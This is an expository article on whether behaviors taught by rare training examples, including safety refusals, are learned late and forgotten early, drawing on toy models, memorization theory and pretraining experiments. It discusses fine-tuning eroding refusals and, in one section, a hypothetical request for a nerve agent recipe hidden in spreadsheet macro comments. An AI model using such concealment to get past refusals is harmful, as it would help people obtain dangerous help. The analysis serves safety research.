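# Behaviors taught by rare training examples: are they learned late and lost early?

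## The claim and a simple model of why it might hold

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit a set of examples. Networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, and further training on other data can undo part of what they have learned. This is a concern for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests, but some situations appear only a handful of times in the training data. If a model learns late to refuse in those situations, and stops refusing early when somebody trains it further, its safety behavior will be weakest where its developers are least likely to have tested it.

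### How a language model learns

Training goes in steps. At each step the training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the right answers lower probability. The program then works out the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, write the step as

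w(t + 1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

where w(t) stands for the parameters after t steps, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The loss is summed over examples, so a kind of example that makes up a thousandth of the data contributes roughly a thousandth of the gradient. All examples also share the same parameters, so an update on one example changes the model's response to others. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, define this interference as the change in the log-probability of one response after an update on another. For a small step, it is roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. The update helps the other response if the gradients point the same way, harms it if they point in opposite directions, and has no effect if they are orthogonal.

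A language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in broad text. Large models train on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, according to Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*. Post-training then uses data that shape the model's behavior as an assistant. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates the difference with two versions of one model and a message from someone who is overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The version with only pretraining continues the text, because nothing in its training marked the message as part of a conversation. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular use, such as answering a company's support questions. It can make the model lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is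 large. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can also damage safety behavior, and that refusals can weaken even when the new data are harmless.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. It is good behavior only in the right context. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) sorts exchanges by whether the instruction is harmful and whether the model complies, and treats the refusal of a safe instruction as unnecessary. Danger is only one reason to decline. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on CoCoNot, a collection of 6,526 requests that a model should not simply comply with. Safety concerns account for 2,596 of them. The others include requests that lack needed information, that the model has no means of carrying out, or that treat it as a human being. A model therefore has to learn to link a context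 to a response, and either the context or the response may be unusual.

### Three claims and several kinds of rarity

Language has a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) starts from word frequencies, which roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 100,000 words followed the law exactly, the most common word would make up about 8 percent of all text and the thousandth less than 0.01 percent, but the 99,000 words ranked below the thousandth would together make up 38 percent. Requests to a chatbot probably have a long tail too, of less common languages, specialist topics and unusual settings.

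The worry about rare refusals bundles three claims:

1. A network learns rare examples later than common ones.
2. It loses sooner what it learned later.
3. Rarely shown safety behaviors follow both rules.

These claims can be true or false independently. A network might learn rare words late and then keep them for good. It might also lose late-learned facts but keep its refusals, or the reverse. To test the claims, researchers need two measurements for each example. The learning time is the point in training after which the model handles the example correctly and keeps doing so, and the forgetting time is the point in later training after which it no longer does. The link between frequency and learning time is fairly clear for single tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn frequent tokens early and infrequent ones substantially later, but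 this finding doesn't establish the order of forgetting.

"Rare" is also ambiguous. Sometimes the response is common in training but the input context is rare. For example, a model may see thousands of refusals in English but only a few dozen in a language with few speakers.

Other examples are unusual because of their responses. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes stock refusals as unlike most of what a model writes, because they use few distinct words and depend on little in the prompt beyond a rough signal of harm. The paper raises the possibility that such responses are easy to learn and easy to overwrite. Fast learning followed by fast loss would be bad for safety, but it would contradict the idea that behaviors are lost early because they are learned late.

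The total number of examples may also be small, whatever they contain. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a compressor of its training data. They derive that when a little new data disturbs a model trained on one large set and one small set, the fit to the small set worsens faster, by a factor of about the ratio of their sizes. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training, so the factor could be several orders of magnitude. Even ordinary refusals in plain English are rare compared with pretraining data, though they need not be rare within post-training. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) counts more than 100,000 safety examples among the roughly 939,000 in the open Tülu 3 dataset, or over a tenth.

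### A model with one parameter

A toy calculation shows why late learning and early loss might go together, though no real network is this simple.

Suppose the model can give either the trained response or a single rival. The margin m is the log-probability of the trained response minus that of the rival. The two are equally likely when m = 0, and the trained response is more likely when m is positive. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, track essentially this quantity for facts in real language models. They compare the correct answer with its strongest alternative and count the fact as forgotten once the margin drops below zero.

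Now let a fraction p of the training examples show the behavior. Under the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is standard for two-way choices, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 raises the margin at a rate of

p / (1 + eᵐ) per step.

The numerator reflects how often the behavior appears. The denominator grows with the margin, so each further example moves the model less once it already favors the right response. Let the margin start at −2, where the trained response has a probability of about 12 percent. If time runs continuously, the equation integrates to

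m + eᵐ = pt − 1.865

after t steps. Setting m to zero gives a learning time of about 2.865/p. Training then stops at step 10,000, and some later training, on other data, lowers every margin by 0.01 a step.

| Frequency p | Steps to learn | Margin after 10,000 steps | Steps of later training until lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 6.90 | 690 |
| 0.01 | 286 | 4.54 | 454 |
| 0.001 | 2,865 | 1.84 | 184 |

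The rare behavior is learned later and lost sooner, as claimed. A hundredfold difference in frequency makes a hundredfold difference in learning time, but the common behavior lasts less than four times as long as the rare one. This is because margins grow more slowly as training continues, and once m is large, it is close to the logarithm of pt. Soudry and colleagues proved this logarithmic growth for gradient descent on any data that a straight boundary can separate. Kunstner and colleagues proved the matching result for classes of unequal frequency, where each class's loss falls in proportion to 1/(frequency × time). More training therefore narrows the relative gap in how long the two behaviors last. After a million steps instead of 10,000, the margins would be about 11.5 for the common behavior and 6.9 for the rare one, and the behaviors would last 1,151 and 690 steps.

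In the toy model, learning a behavior late does not by itself cause the model to lose it early. Retention depends on the behavior's margin when the later training begins, and rare behaviors have had too few examples to build up a large one. Suppose that developers introduce a common behavior, with p = 0.1, only at step 9,000. The model learns it at about step 9,029, whereas it learns the rare behavior at step 2,865. By step 10,000 the common behavior's margin is 4.54, and it lasts 270 steps longer than the rare one. This matters for refusals, which models learn mostly in post-training, late but from many examples close together.

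### What the model takes for granted

In the toy model, the link between rarity and late learning depends on plain gradient descent. Language models have mostly trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Kunstner and colleagues found that, on a small GPT-2 model, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. They also proved, for a simplified problem, that sign descent, which ignores the size of the gradient and which they use as a stand-in for Adam, learns all classes at a rate that does not depend on frequency. If the toy model uses sign descent, both behaviors are learned at the same rate, reach the same margin and, under equal interference, vanish at the same step. Adam does not equalize learning this fully. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative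 Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Adam can still leave large gaps in error between classes, which a newer optimizer, Muon, evens out.

The calculation also gives each behavior its own parameter, whereas in a real network behaviors compete throughout training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted invented tasks into the pretraining text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks in order of frequency. The researchers then kept the total number of examples fixed but grouped them, with N examples every N batches, and the models did worse at the task when the gaps were wider. In small models, updates for common material undid the rare task before its next appearance, while larger models retained enough to build on. Here forgetting partly causes late learning, which reverses the causal order in the claim.

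Progress on rare examples can also reverse during training. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) describes a network that learned a wave-shaped rule with some exceptions. When exceptions made up 2.5 percent of the data, the network first moved substantially toward the right answers for them, then slid back toward the general rule, and recovered only later. When they made up 30 or 40 percent, most of the slide disappeared. A developer who stopped training during the slide would find a rare behavior weaker than it had been earlier, even without a later stage of training.

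The explanation for early loss is even less well supported, because the loss of 0.01 a step is purely an assumption. A behavior with margin m that loses an amount d at each step lasts m/d steps, and d may differ between behaviors. If the later data do not interfere with the rare behavior, d is zero and the model never loses it, however small its margin. If they lower its margin by 0.02 a step, it lasts 92 steps instead of 184. If the new data mainly contradict the common behavior and lower its margin by 0.04 a step, the model loses that behavior first, after about 170 steps. How much the new data conflict with the old is separate from how often the old behavior appeared. Experiments on facts, images and refusals test these assumptions, with mixed results.

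A steady decline is only one form of interference. Ren and colleagues distinguish collision, in which a few strongly conflicting updates cause the damage, from erosion, in which many weak conflicts add up. In their example of erosion, a model should answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Training on worked arithmetic problems gradually shifted it toward opening with an explanation, although each update could be nearly harmless alone. The toy model describes erosion. A severe enough collision would push large and small margins below zero together, so the extra examples of the common behavior would have protected it very little.

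A large margin may also shrink faster. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a "rebound force" that pulls a model back from its current state. This force grows as the model gives the desired responses more reliably, and also as those responses become less varied. Ji and colleagues report that more deeply aligned models return faster toward their pretraining behavior when fine-tuned against that alignment. If large margins do shrink faster, a constant 0.01 overstates the protection they give.

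Su and Zhang give a more practical reason to distrust such arithmetic. They tracked 64 facts at a time while fine-tuning models on other material, and built a linear model of how each fact's margin responds to small parameter changes. At the main learning rate, the predicted margin changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.974 or higher, but five predictions of forgetting based on the linear model failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the linear model on.

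A margin below zero means that the model has stopped producing the old behavior, but the behavior may survive in some form internally. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied models pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped following the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. Similarly, Huang, Chen and Dong found that models whose safety behavior had weakened relearned it substantially faster than they had first learned it.

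## Why some rare examples must be memorized

The toy model gave each behavior a separate parameter, so only examples of a behavior could teach it. Real networks often learn a rare behavior without examples of it, because a pattern learned from common cases also covers the rare one. When no pattern covers a rare example, the network has to store that example's answer. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out how much accuracy a learning algorithm loses if it doesn't store such answers. The theory concerns classifiers, which assign a label to an input, such as the name of the animal in a photograph.

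Feldman wanted to explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit even outliers and mislabelled images in their training data. Image classifiers typically fit 95 to 100 percent of their training labels, even when they get only 50 to 80 percent of new images right, so they must fit these odd examples too. The standard theory treats this as a fault, because fitting an odd example makes the model more complex for no apparent benefit.

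### The memorization score

Imagine training many networks on the same dataset, varying only the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. Then remove one example and train many more. The memorization score of that example is

mem = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

Suppose 95 percent of the networks label an unusual photograph of a bobsled correctly after training on it, but only 20 percent do so without it. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.75. For an ordinary photograph, the two figures might be 99 and 98 percent, giving a score of 0.01, because a network can learn to label it from other photographs. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

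The score measures how much the answer depends on one example, not whether the network has stored that example word for word or pixel by pixel. The definition implies that a network's error rate on an example after training on it equals its error rate without it, minus the score. If networks usually get an example wrong without having trained on it, they can fit it only by memorizing its label.

### Why a kind seen once looks like noise

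Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, or kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide into kinds by species, pose and surroundings. Every example of a kind has the same label, but the algorithm doesn't know how common each kind is and has at most a rough idea of which frequencies occur.

In a dataset of n examples with a long tail, many kinds of example appear exactly once. Some of these kinds have a frequency of about 1/n, so we would expect to see them about once. Memorizing such an example probably improves accuracy on the whole kind, which will keep appearing in new data. Other kinds are so rare that their single appearance was a fluke, and memorizing them gains almost nothing. Both have a count of one, so the algorithm can't keep the useful examples without also keeping the useless ones. By the same reasoning, fitting a single example whose label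 may be wrong is still the best policy as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other.

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on skipping these examples. For any learning algorithm,

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples it gets wrong)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The expression α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a kind with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws. So τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that did appear once, and each one the algorithm gets wrong costs it, on average, that share of future cases. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

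### A worked case

Feldman discusses a mixture with only two frequencies, which is simple enough to calculate by hand. For example, there might be 1,000 training examples and two equally likely labels, with no pattern connecting the labels of different kinds of examples. Half of the data comes from uncommon kinds and half from very rare ones.

| | Number of kinds | Frequency of each | Kinds expected to appear once | Error avoided by memorizing them |
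|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 9.2 points |
| Very rare | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.025 points |

About 684 kinds appear once, and 27 percent of them are uncommon rather than very rare, so the average frequency of all 684, τ₁, is about 0.00027. An algorithm that guesses on all of them gets about 342 wrong, which adds 342 × 0.00027, or 9.2 percentage points, to its error. Even the best possible algorithm errs on about 34 percent of new cases, since many kinds never appear in training, so the guessing algorithm errs on about 43 percent.

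An algorithm given the true frequencies could skip nearly three quarters of the memorized labels and lose only 0.025 points, but no algorithm can identify those labels from the counts alone.

The error added by ignoring lone examples, those that are the only one of their kind in the dataset, comes from kinds with a frequency near 1/n. Suppose the 500 uncommon kinds were instead 50 kinds, each making up a hundredth of the data. Almost none of these would appear just once, so nearly all the lone examples would belong to very rare kinds, and ignoring them all would add less than 0.04 points of error. A dataset can therefore have many rare examples even when memorizing them would barely reduce an algorithm's error.

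Under Zipf's law there is no such gap. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Each of these that the algorithm gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of examples. In a problem with ten equally common labels, an algorithm that fits these examples poorly would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15 percent.

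Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so these calculations apply only if learning the label of one example also changes the model's predictions for other examples of its kind. Feldman calls this coupling, and the weaker it is, the less the algorithm loses by not memorizing. Feldman proves that coupling holds for some linear classifiers with very many input dimensions, and argues that deep networks probably have it too because they partly resemble such classifiers.

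The claim that nobody can tell a useful single example from a useless one is also weaker for real data than in the theorem, which assumes inputs without any structure that could help separate them. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize existing frameworks for lumping valid but unusual examples together with noise. They describe measurements that could help separate the two, such as whether separately trained models agree on an example.

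### Tests on image datasets

Feldman's paper could offer only indirect evidence that memorization improves accuracy. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the finished model, so the model can't memorize individual labels. In results that Feldman cites, this kind of training lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. Private training may hurt accuracy in other ways, so these losses can't be attributed to the lack of memorization alone.

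Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory more directly. Computing memorization scores by removing one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Instead, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70 percent of the data. Each image was missing from about 30 percent of the training sets, so they could estimate every score from the same runs by comparing networks that had trained on the image with networks that had not. They used the same method to estimate influence, which is how much training on one image raised the chance of labelling a particular test image correctly.

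About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than random ones, though the difference is modest for so many images. The high-scoring images the researchers inspected were a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts.

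The theory also predicts that a memorized image that is the only representative of its kind should help with a few similar test images and hardly any others. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class, in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, nearly 9 percent of the test set. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large.

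They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The researchers had chosen the training images for their effect on those test images, so a large drop there is unsurprising. The very small change in accuracy on the other 91 percent of the test set is more informative.

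Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs taken together, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sources.

### Combining rare features

In these tests, memorizing an image helped with test images that resembled it. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) examines whether a model can also combine things it has memorized separately. Its theory covers linear models, in which each feature of the input adds a fixed amount to the output. Common features appear often enough for the model to learn their contributions well. If an example contains one rare feature among common ones, subtracting the known contributions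 from the output leaves the rare feature's contribution, so a single example can be enough to learn it. Once the model has learned two rare features this way, it can predict the output for an input that contains both, even if they never appeared together in training.

The researchers also tested this with small neural networks. Each input consisted of three images, and the network had to predict the sum of the numbers they represented. Most images were handwritten digits, but the researchers added ten characters from other alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and showed each one exactly once. The test inputs contained two of these characters. Three networks that processed the images separately before combining the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers applied strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that kept the networks from memorizing, the losses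 rose to between 0.64 and 2.87.

A fourth network, which mixed the three images together from its first layer, had a loss of about 23 either way. Memorization helped only the networks whose design already suited the task, which mostly requires adding up separate results. The test also reused the images of rare characters that the networks had trained on, so only the combinations were new, and the experiment doesn't show whether the networks would have recognized the same character in different handwriting. Strong weight decay may also have impaired other things besides memorization. Zhou and colleagues add that memorization can worsen performance on combinations when a rare feature has a wrong label or occurs alongside something else by coincidence.

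### A refusal shown once

None of this work studied refusals, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the post-training data contain one conversation in which a user hides a request for a nerve agent recipe in the comments of a spreadsheet macro, and the model declines. Refusals are common in the data, but requests hidden this way are rare. If the model has learned a general rule from thousands of other refusals to decline requests for chemical weapons, and applies it here, it would probably have refused without this example, and the example's memorization score would be close to zero. If the model doesn't apply the rule to spreadsheet comments, it has to memorize the example, and the score would be high.

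Whether a model learned a general rule or memorized one example matters when another user hides a similar request in a different file format and different words. A general rule that covers disguised requests would still apply, but a memorized example would help only if the network represents the new prompt as nearly the same as the old one, which is the coupling that Feldman had to assume. Testing the model on the original prompt can't show which it learned. Developers would have to train with and without the example and compare refusals on reworded versions.

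A network can learn a general rule and memorize individual examples at the same time. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a learner whose training labels mostly follow a rule but are partly random. It scores the learner separately on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the random labels. In some of the simpler models, the settings that are best for the rule make recall worse, though deeper networks largely reduce this conflict. Measuring a learned refusal similarly requires two scores, one for the trained prompt and one for new prompts that call for the same decision.

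Memorization can also hide that a model has learned the wrong rule. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on artificial data in which a misleading feature matched the correct label 90 percent of the time, while a feature that was harder to learn always determined it. The models learned the misleading feature first. The exceptions, where that feature was wrong, eventually forced the models to use the reliable one, but only if the examples had no features unique to them. When they did, the models memorized the exceptions, reached zero training loss without learning the reliable feature, and failed on new exceptions. A language model might similarly get every training prompt right by learning to refuse prompts that contain alarming words and memorizing the few refusals in its training data whose prompts contain none.

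One example also gives the model little indication of which details matter. The refusal might depend on the nerve agent, the spreadsheet or the user's tone. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a text. Any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy must store nearly all the information in many of the examples that are the only one of their kind, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. Their proof assumes the kinds of example are independent of one another, which they acknowledge is a considerable simplification for natural language.

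Feldman's bound also fits refusals poorly because it weights a mistake by how often that kind of example comes up. A context that occurs once in a million conversations hardly counts, but someone looking for harmful help can deliberately choose that context and use it repeatedly. Refusing there may therefore be useful even if it barely improves average accuracy.

The theory also doesn't address when examples are learned or forgotten. The memorization score compares finished models, so it doesn't depend on whether a network learned an example early or late in training. It counts correct answers without measuring the margin, so an answer that the model barely prefers can score as high as one that it strongly prefers. The theory also omits any later training that could erase what the model memorized, so experiments are needed to test whether memorized examples are lost early. *What is the role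 of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that image classifiers forgot highly memorized examples faster than others, although memorization scores correlated only moderately with learning time.

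## Rare words and facts during language-model pretraining

The evidence that networks learn rare things late is strongest for pretraining. Developers of open models save copies of the model (checkpoints) at regular points during training, and researchers can search the training text to count how often each word or fact appears. It is harder to establish whether models also lose rare facts sooner, partly because the same facts keep reappearing during pretraining.

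### Frequency and learning time

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and measured its loss on each token in a fixed sample of text at successive checkpoints. A token's loss usually stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The paper fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the middle of the drop as the token's learning time. The finding that models learn frequent tokens first comes from averaging these times within groups of similarly frequent tokens.

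The measurements are of tokens in context, so even a common word could be learned late if the surrounding passage made it hard to predict. Tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of preceding text to be predicted well were learned later than tokens that needed only a few, and code was learned later than books or web pages. These properties overlap with rarity because a long, specific context seldom recurs, so the averages can't show how much of the delay comes from frequency alone.

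Models can also learn facts late for reasons other than rarity, such as needing more of the preceding text to identify the right answer. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested this with models trained on an artificial language in which each fact had a right answer and a rival. For some facts, chosen at random, a short piece of the preceding text was enough to tell the two apart, while otherwise identical facts required a longer piece. Among the facts that models learned fairly early (the 10th to 20th percentiles of each group), those that required the longer piece took about 4.3 times as many steps to learn. In a further experiment with three model designs and two artificial languages, this ratio ranged from 1.75 to 2.86.

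Simple counts still predict learning time fairly well. Before training began, Picozzi measured how strongly short word sequences in the training text favored the right answer to a factual prompt over its rival. For three open Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, he used these counts to predict when each model would settle on the right answer. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

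Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris". After 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, frequency was only weakly related to recall. By 30,000 steps, or about 125 billion tokens, the correlation between a fact's log frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.95, and it was still 0.93 at 400,000 steps. Accuracy in English reached about 80 percent by 50,000 steps and hardly rose afterwards.

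Many individual facts depart from this trend. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the frequency cutoff that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. The best cutoff classified 82 percent of facts correctly in English but only 60 percent in Spanish. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the cutoff. They attribute many such cases to transfer from English, mostly for facts about names, which languages with the same script often share. These facts were common in English, so the model could recall them without many examples in the language of the question.

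### What an exposure adds and how long it lasts

Researchers can't choose when a model is trained on a given fact in natural text, so Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, invented facts and inserted them into the training data. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. They then resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints already trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. Training continued on the original data in the original order, except that the invented passages replaced small parts of some batches. Each batch contained 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4 million tokens.

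Forty of the passages appeared ten times each, word for word, at intervals of 100 steps. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but were reworded each time, and the remaining 40 appeared only once. After 1,000 steps the researchers stopped inserting passages and trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text.

They measured what the models had learned with 15 unfinished sentences for each passage, recording the log-probability of the phrase that completes each one. Five sentences came directly from the passage, five reworded those, and five required combining facts from different parts of it.

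Each exposure raised the log-probability sharply, and it then declined until the next exposure. The rise was largest for exact sentences and smallest for combined facts. The first exposure added the most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but checkpoints that had trained for longer gained no more than earlier ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that long pretraining helps because the model is exposed to more facts more often, not because it learns them faster.

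They measured forgetting by the share of the total gain that remained, which they call retainability:

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the correct phrase, "before" is the moment before the first exposure, and "peak" is the highest point in the 50 steps after the last exposure. The peak comes a little after the exposure because the optimizer spreads the effect of each batch over several steps. If ℓ were −8 before the first exposure, −4 at the peak and −7 later, retainability would be 0.25.

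Retainability fell in a nearly straight line when the researchers plotted it against the logarithm of time:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

With base-ten logarithms, the decay constant a is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time the number of steps since the peak grows tenfold. If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between 10 and 100 steps after the peak, and another quarter between 100 and 1,000 steps. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then slows, whereas the margin model loses the same amount at every step.

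The researchers also repeated the experiment with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. These are the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens:

| Test | Batch 2,048, repeated text | Batch 2,048, paraphrased text | Batch 128, repeated text | Batch 128, paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentences | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
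| Reworded sentences | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combined facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With large batches, the model forgot facts more slowly if the training text had paraphrased them. Repeating the same text produced a larger gain at first, but by step 2,000 the repeated and paraphrased passages had reached similar levels. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicate documents from training data improves models. However, paraphrasing had no such advantage with small batches, and at the corresponding checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, paraphrased facts decayed slightly faster than repeated ones (0.26 against 0.24 for exact sentences).

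The rate of forgetting also depends on the learning rate. The last checkpoint forgot exact sentences from repeated text more slowly than the middle one did (decay constants of 0.20 and 0.25). When the researchers gave all the checkpoints the same learning rate, the last one no longer forgot more slowly. Its slower forgetting came from the lower learning rate that developers use late in pretraining, not from greater stability in a more mature model.

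### The learnability threshold

If the fitted line continues downward, retainability eventually reaches zero, meaning the model has lost the entire gain. Chang and colleagues propose that this point sets a learnability threshold. If the model is trained on the fact again before then, it can build on what remains of the earlier gain, until the fact becomes probable enough to appear in its answers. If the gaps between exposures are longer than the threshold, every exposure starts from zero, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains.

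The paper's appendix gives the thresholds as logarithms of token counts without stating the base. It has to be ten, because with natural logarithms a typical value of 11 would mean about 60,000 tokens, far less than a single batch. For the same checkpoint as before, the thresholds in billions of tokens are:

| Test | Batch 2,048, repeated text | Batch 2,048, paraphrased text | Batch 128, repeated text | Batch 128, paraphrased text |
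|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentences | 105 | 234 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Reworded sentences | 95 | 87 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Combined facts | 209 | 759 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

A threshold of 105 billion tokens corresponds to about 25,000 steps. A fact that appeared once every 105 billion tokens would occur about 14 times in 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

Smaller batches reduce this threshold by a factor of 37 when it is measured in tokens, mostly because each step covers less text. A batch of 128 sequences contains a sixteenth as many tokens, so the model takes 16 times as many steps to get through the same text. Measured in steps, the threshold falls only from about 25,000 to about 10,800. But tokens are the relevant unit for a fact that appears at a fixed rate in the text, so with smaller batches the fact must appear far more often for the model to retain any of it. The comparison covers only two batch sizes,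 and the researchers restarted the optimizer for the smaller one.

These thresholds are extrapolations. The models trained for 1,500 steps after the last insertions, and at that point the fitted line has about 30 percent of the gain left. It reaches zero at about 25,000 steps. If the decay constant fell from 0.25 to 0.20 after step 1,500, the threshold would double to about 50,000 steps. The curves describe forgetting after ten exposures 100 steps apart, and the researchers didn't test longer gaps. They note that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the data. Because they measured probabilities rather than written answers, they can't say how large a gain is needed before the fact appears in a model's answers.

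Even if the fitted line is right, the threshold may not be a sharp boundary. Suppose that each exposure adds one unit to a fact's log-probability, and that each addition decays independently to zero over 25,000 steps. If the fact appears every 10,000 steps, a total of only 0.12 units remains just before the next exposure. If it appears every 1,000 steps, 2.4 units remain, and if it appears every 100 steps, about 27 remain. A fact could therefore appear more than twice as often as the threshold requires and still accumulate almost no gain. These totals would stop growing after 25,000 steps, because older additions would have disappeared, unless forgetting slowed as the learning rate fell.

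The direct evidence on spacing itself still comes from the invented tasks of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, which models learned less well when the examples were further apart.

Limited capacity can also keep a model from learning rare facts. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, treat a language model as a compressor with limited space. Such a model reduces its loss most by storing the most frequent patterns, so it should learn grammar first and then facts in order of frequency. The researchers tested this on artificial data about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Models failed to learn facts that appeared below a certain frequency, even after sufficient training, and this cutoff was lower for larger models.

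In this account, a model fails to learn a fact because more common material has taken up the available space, no matter how close together the fact's appearances are. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because larger models also forget more slowly. For exact sentences from repeated text, the threshold at the middle checkpoint was about 40 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and 105 billion for the larger model.

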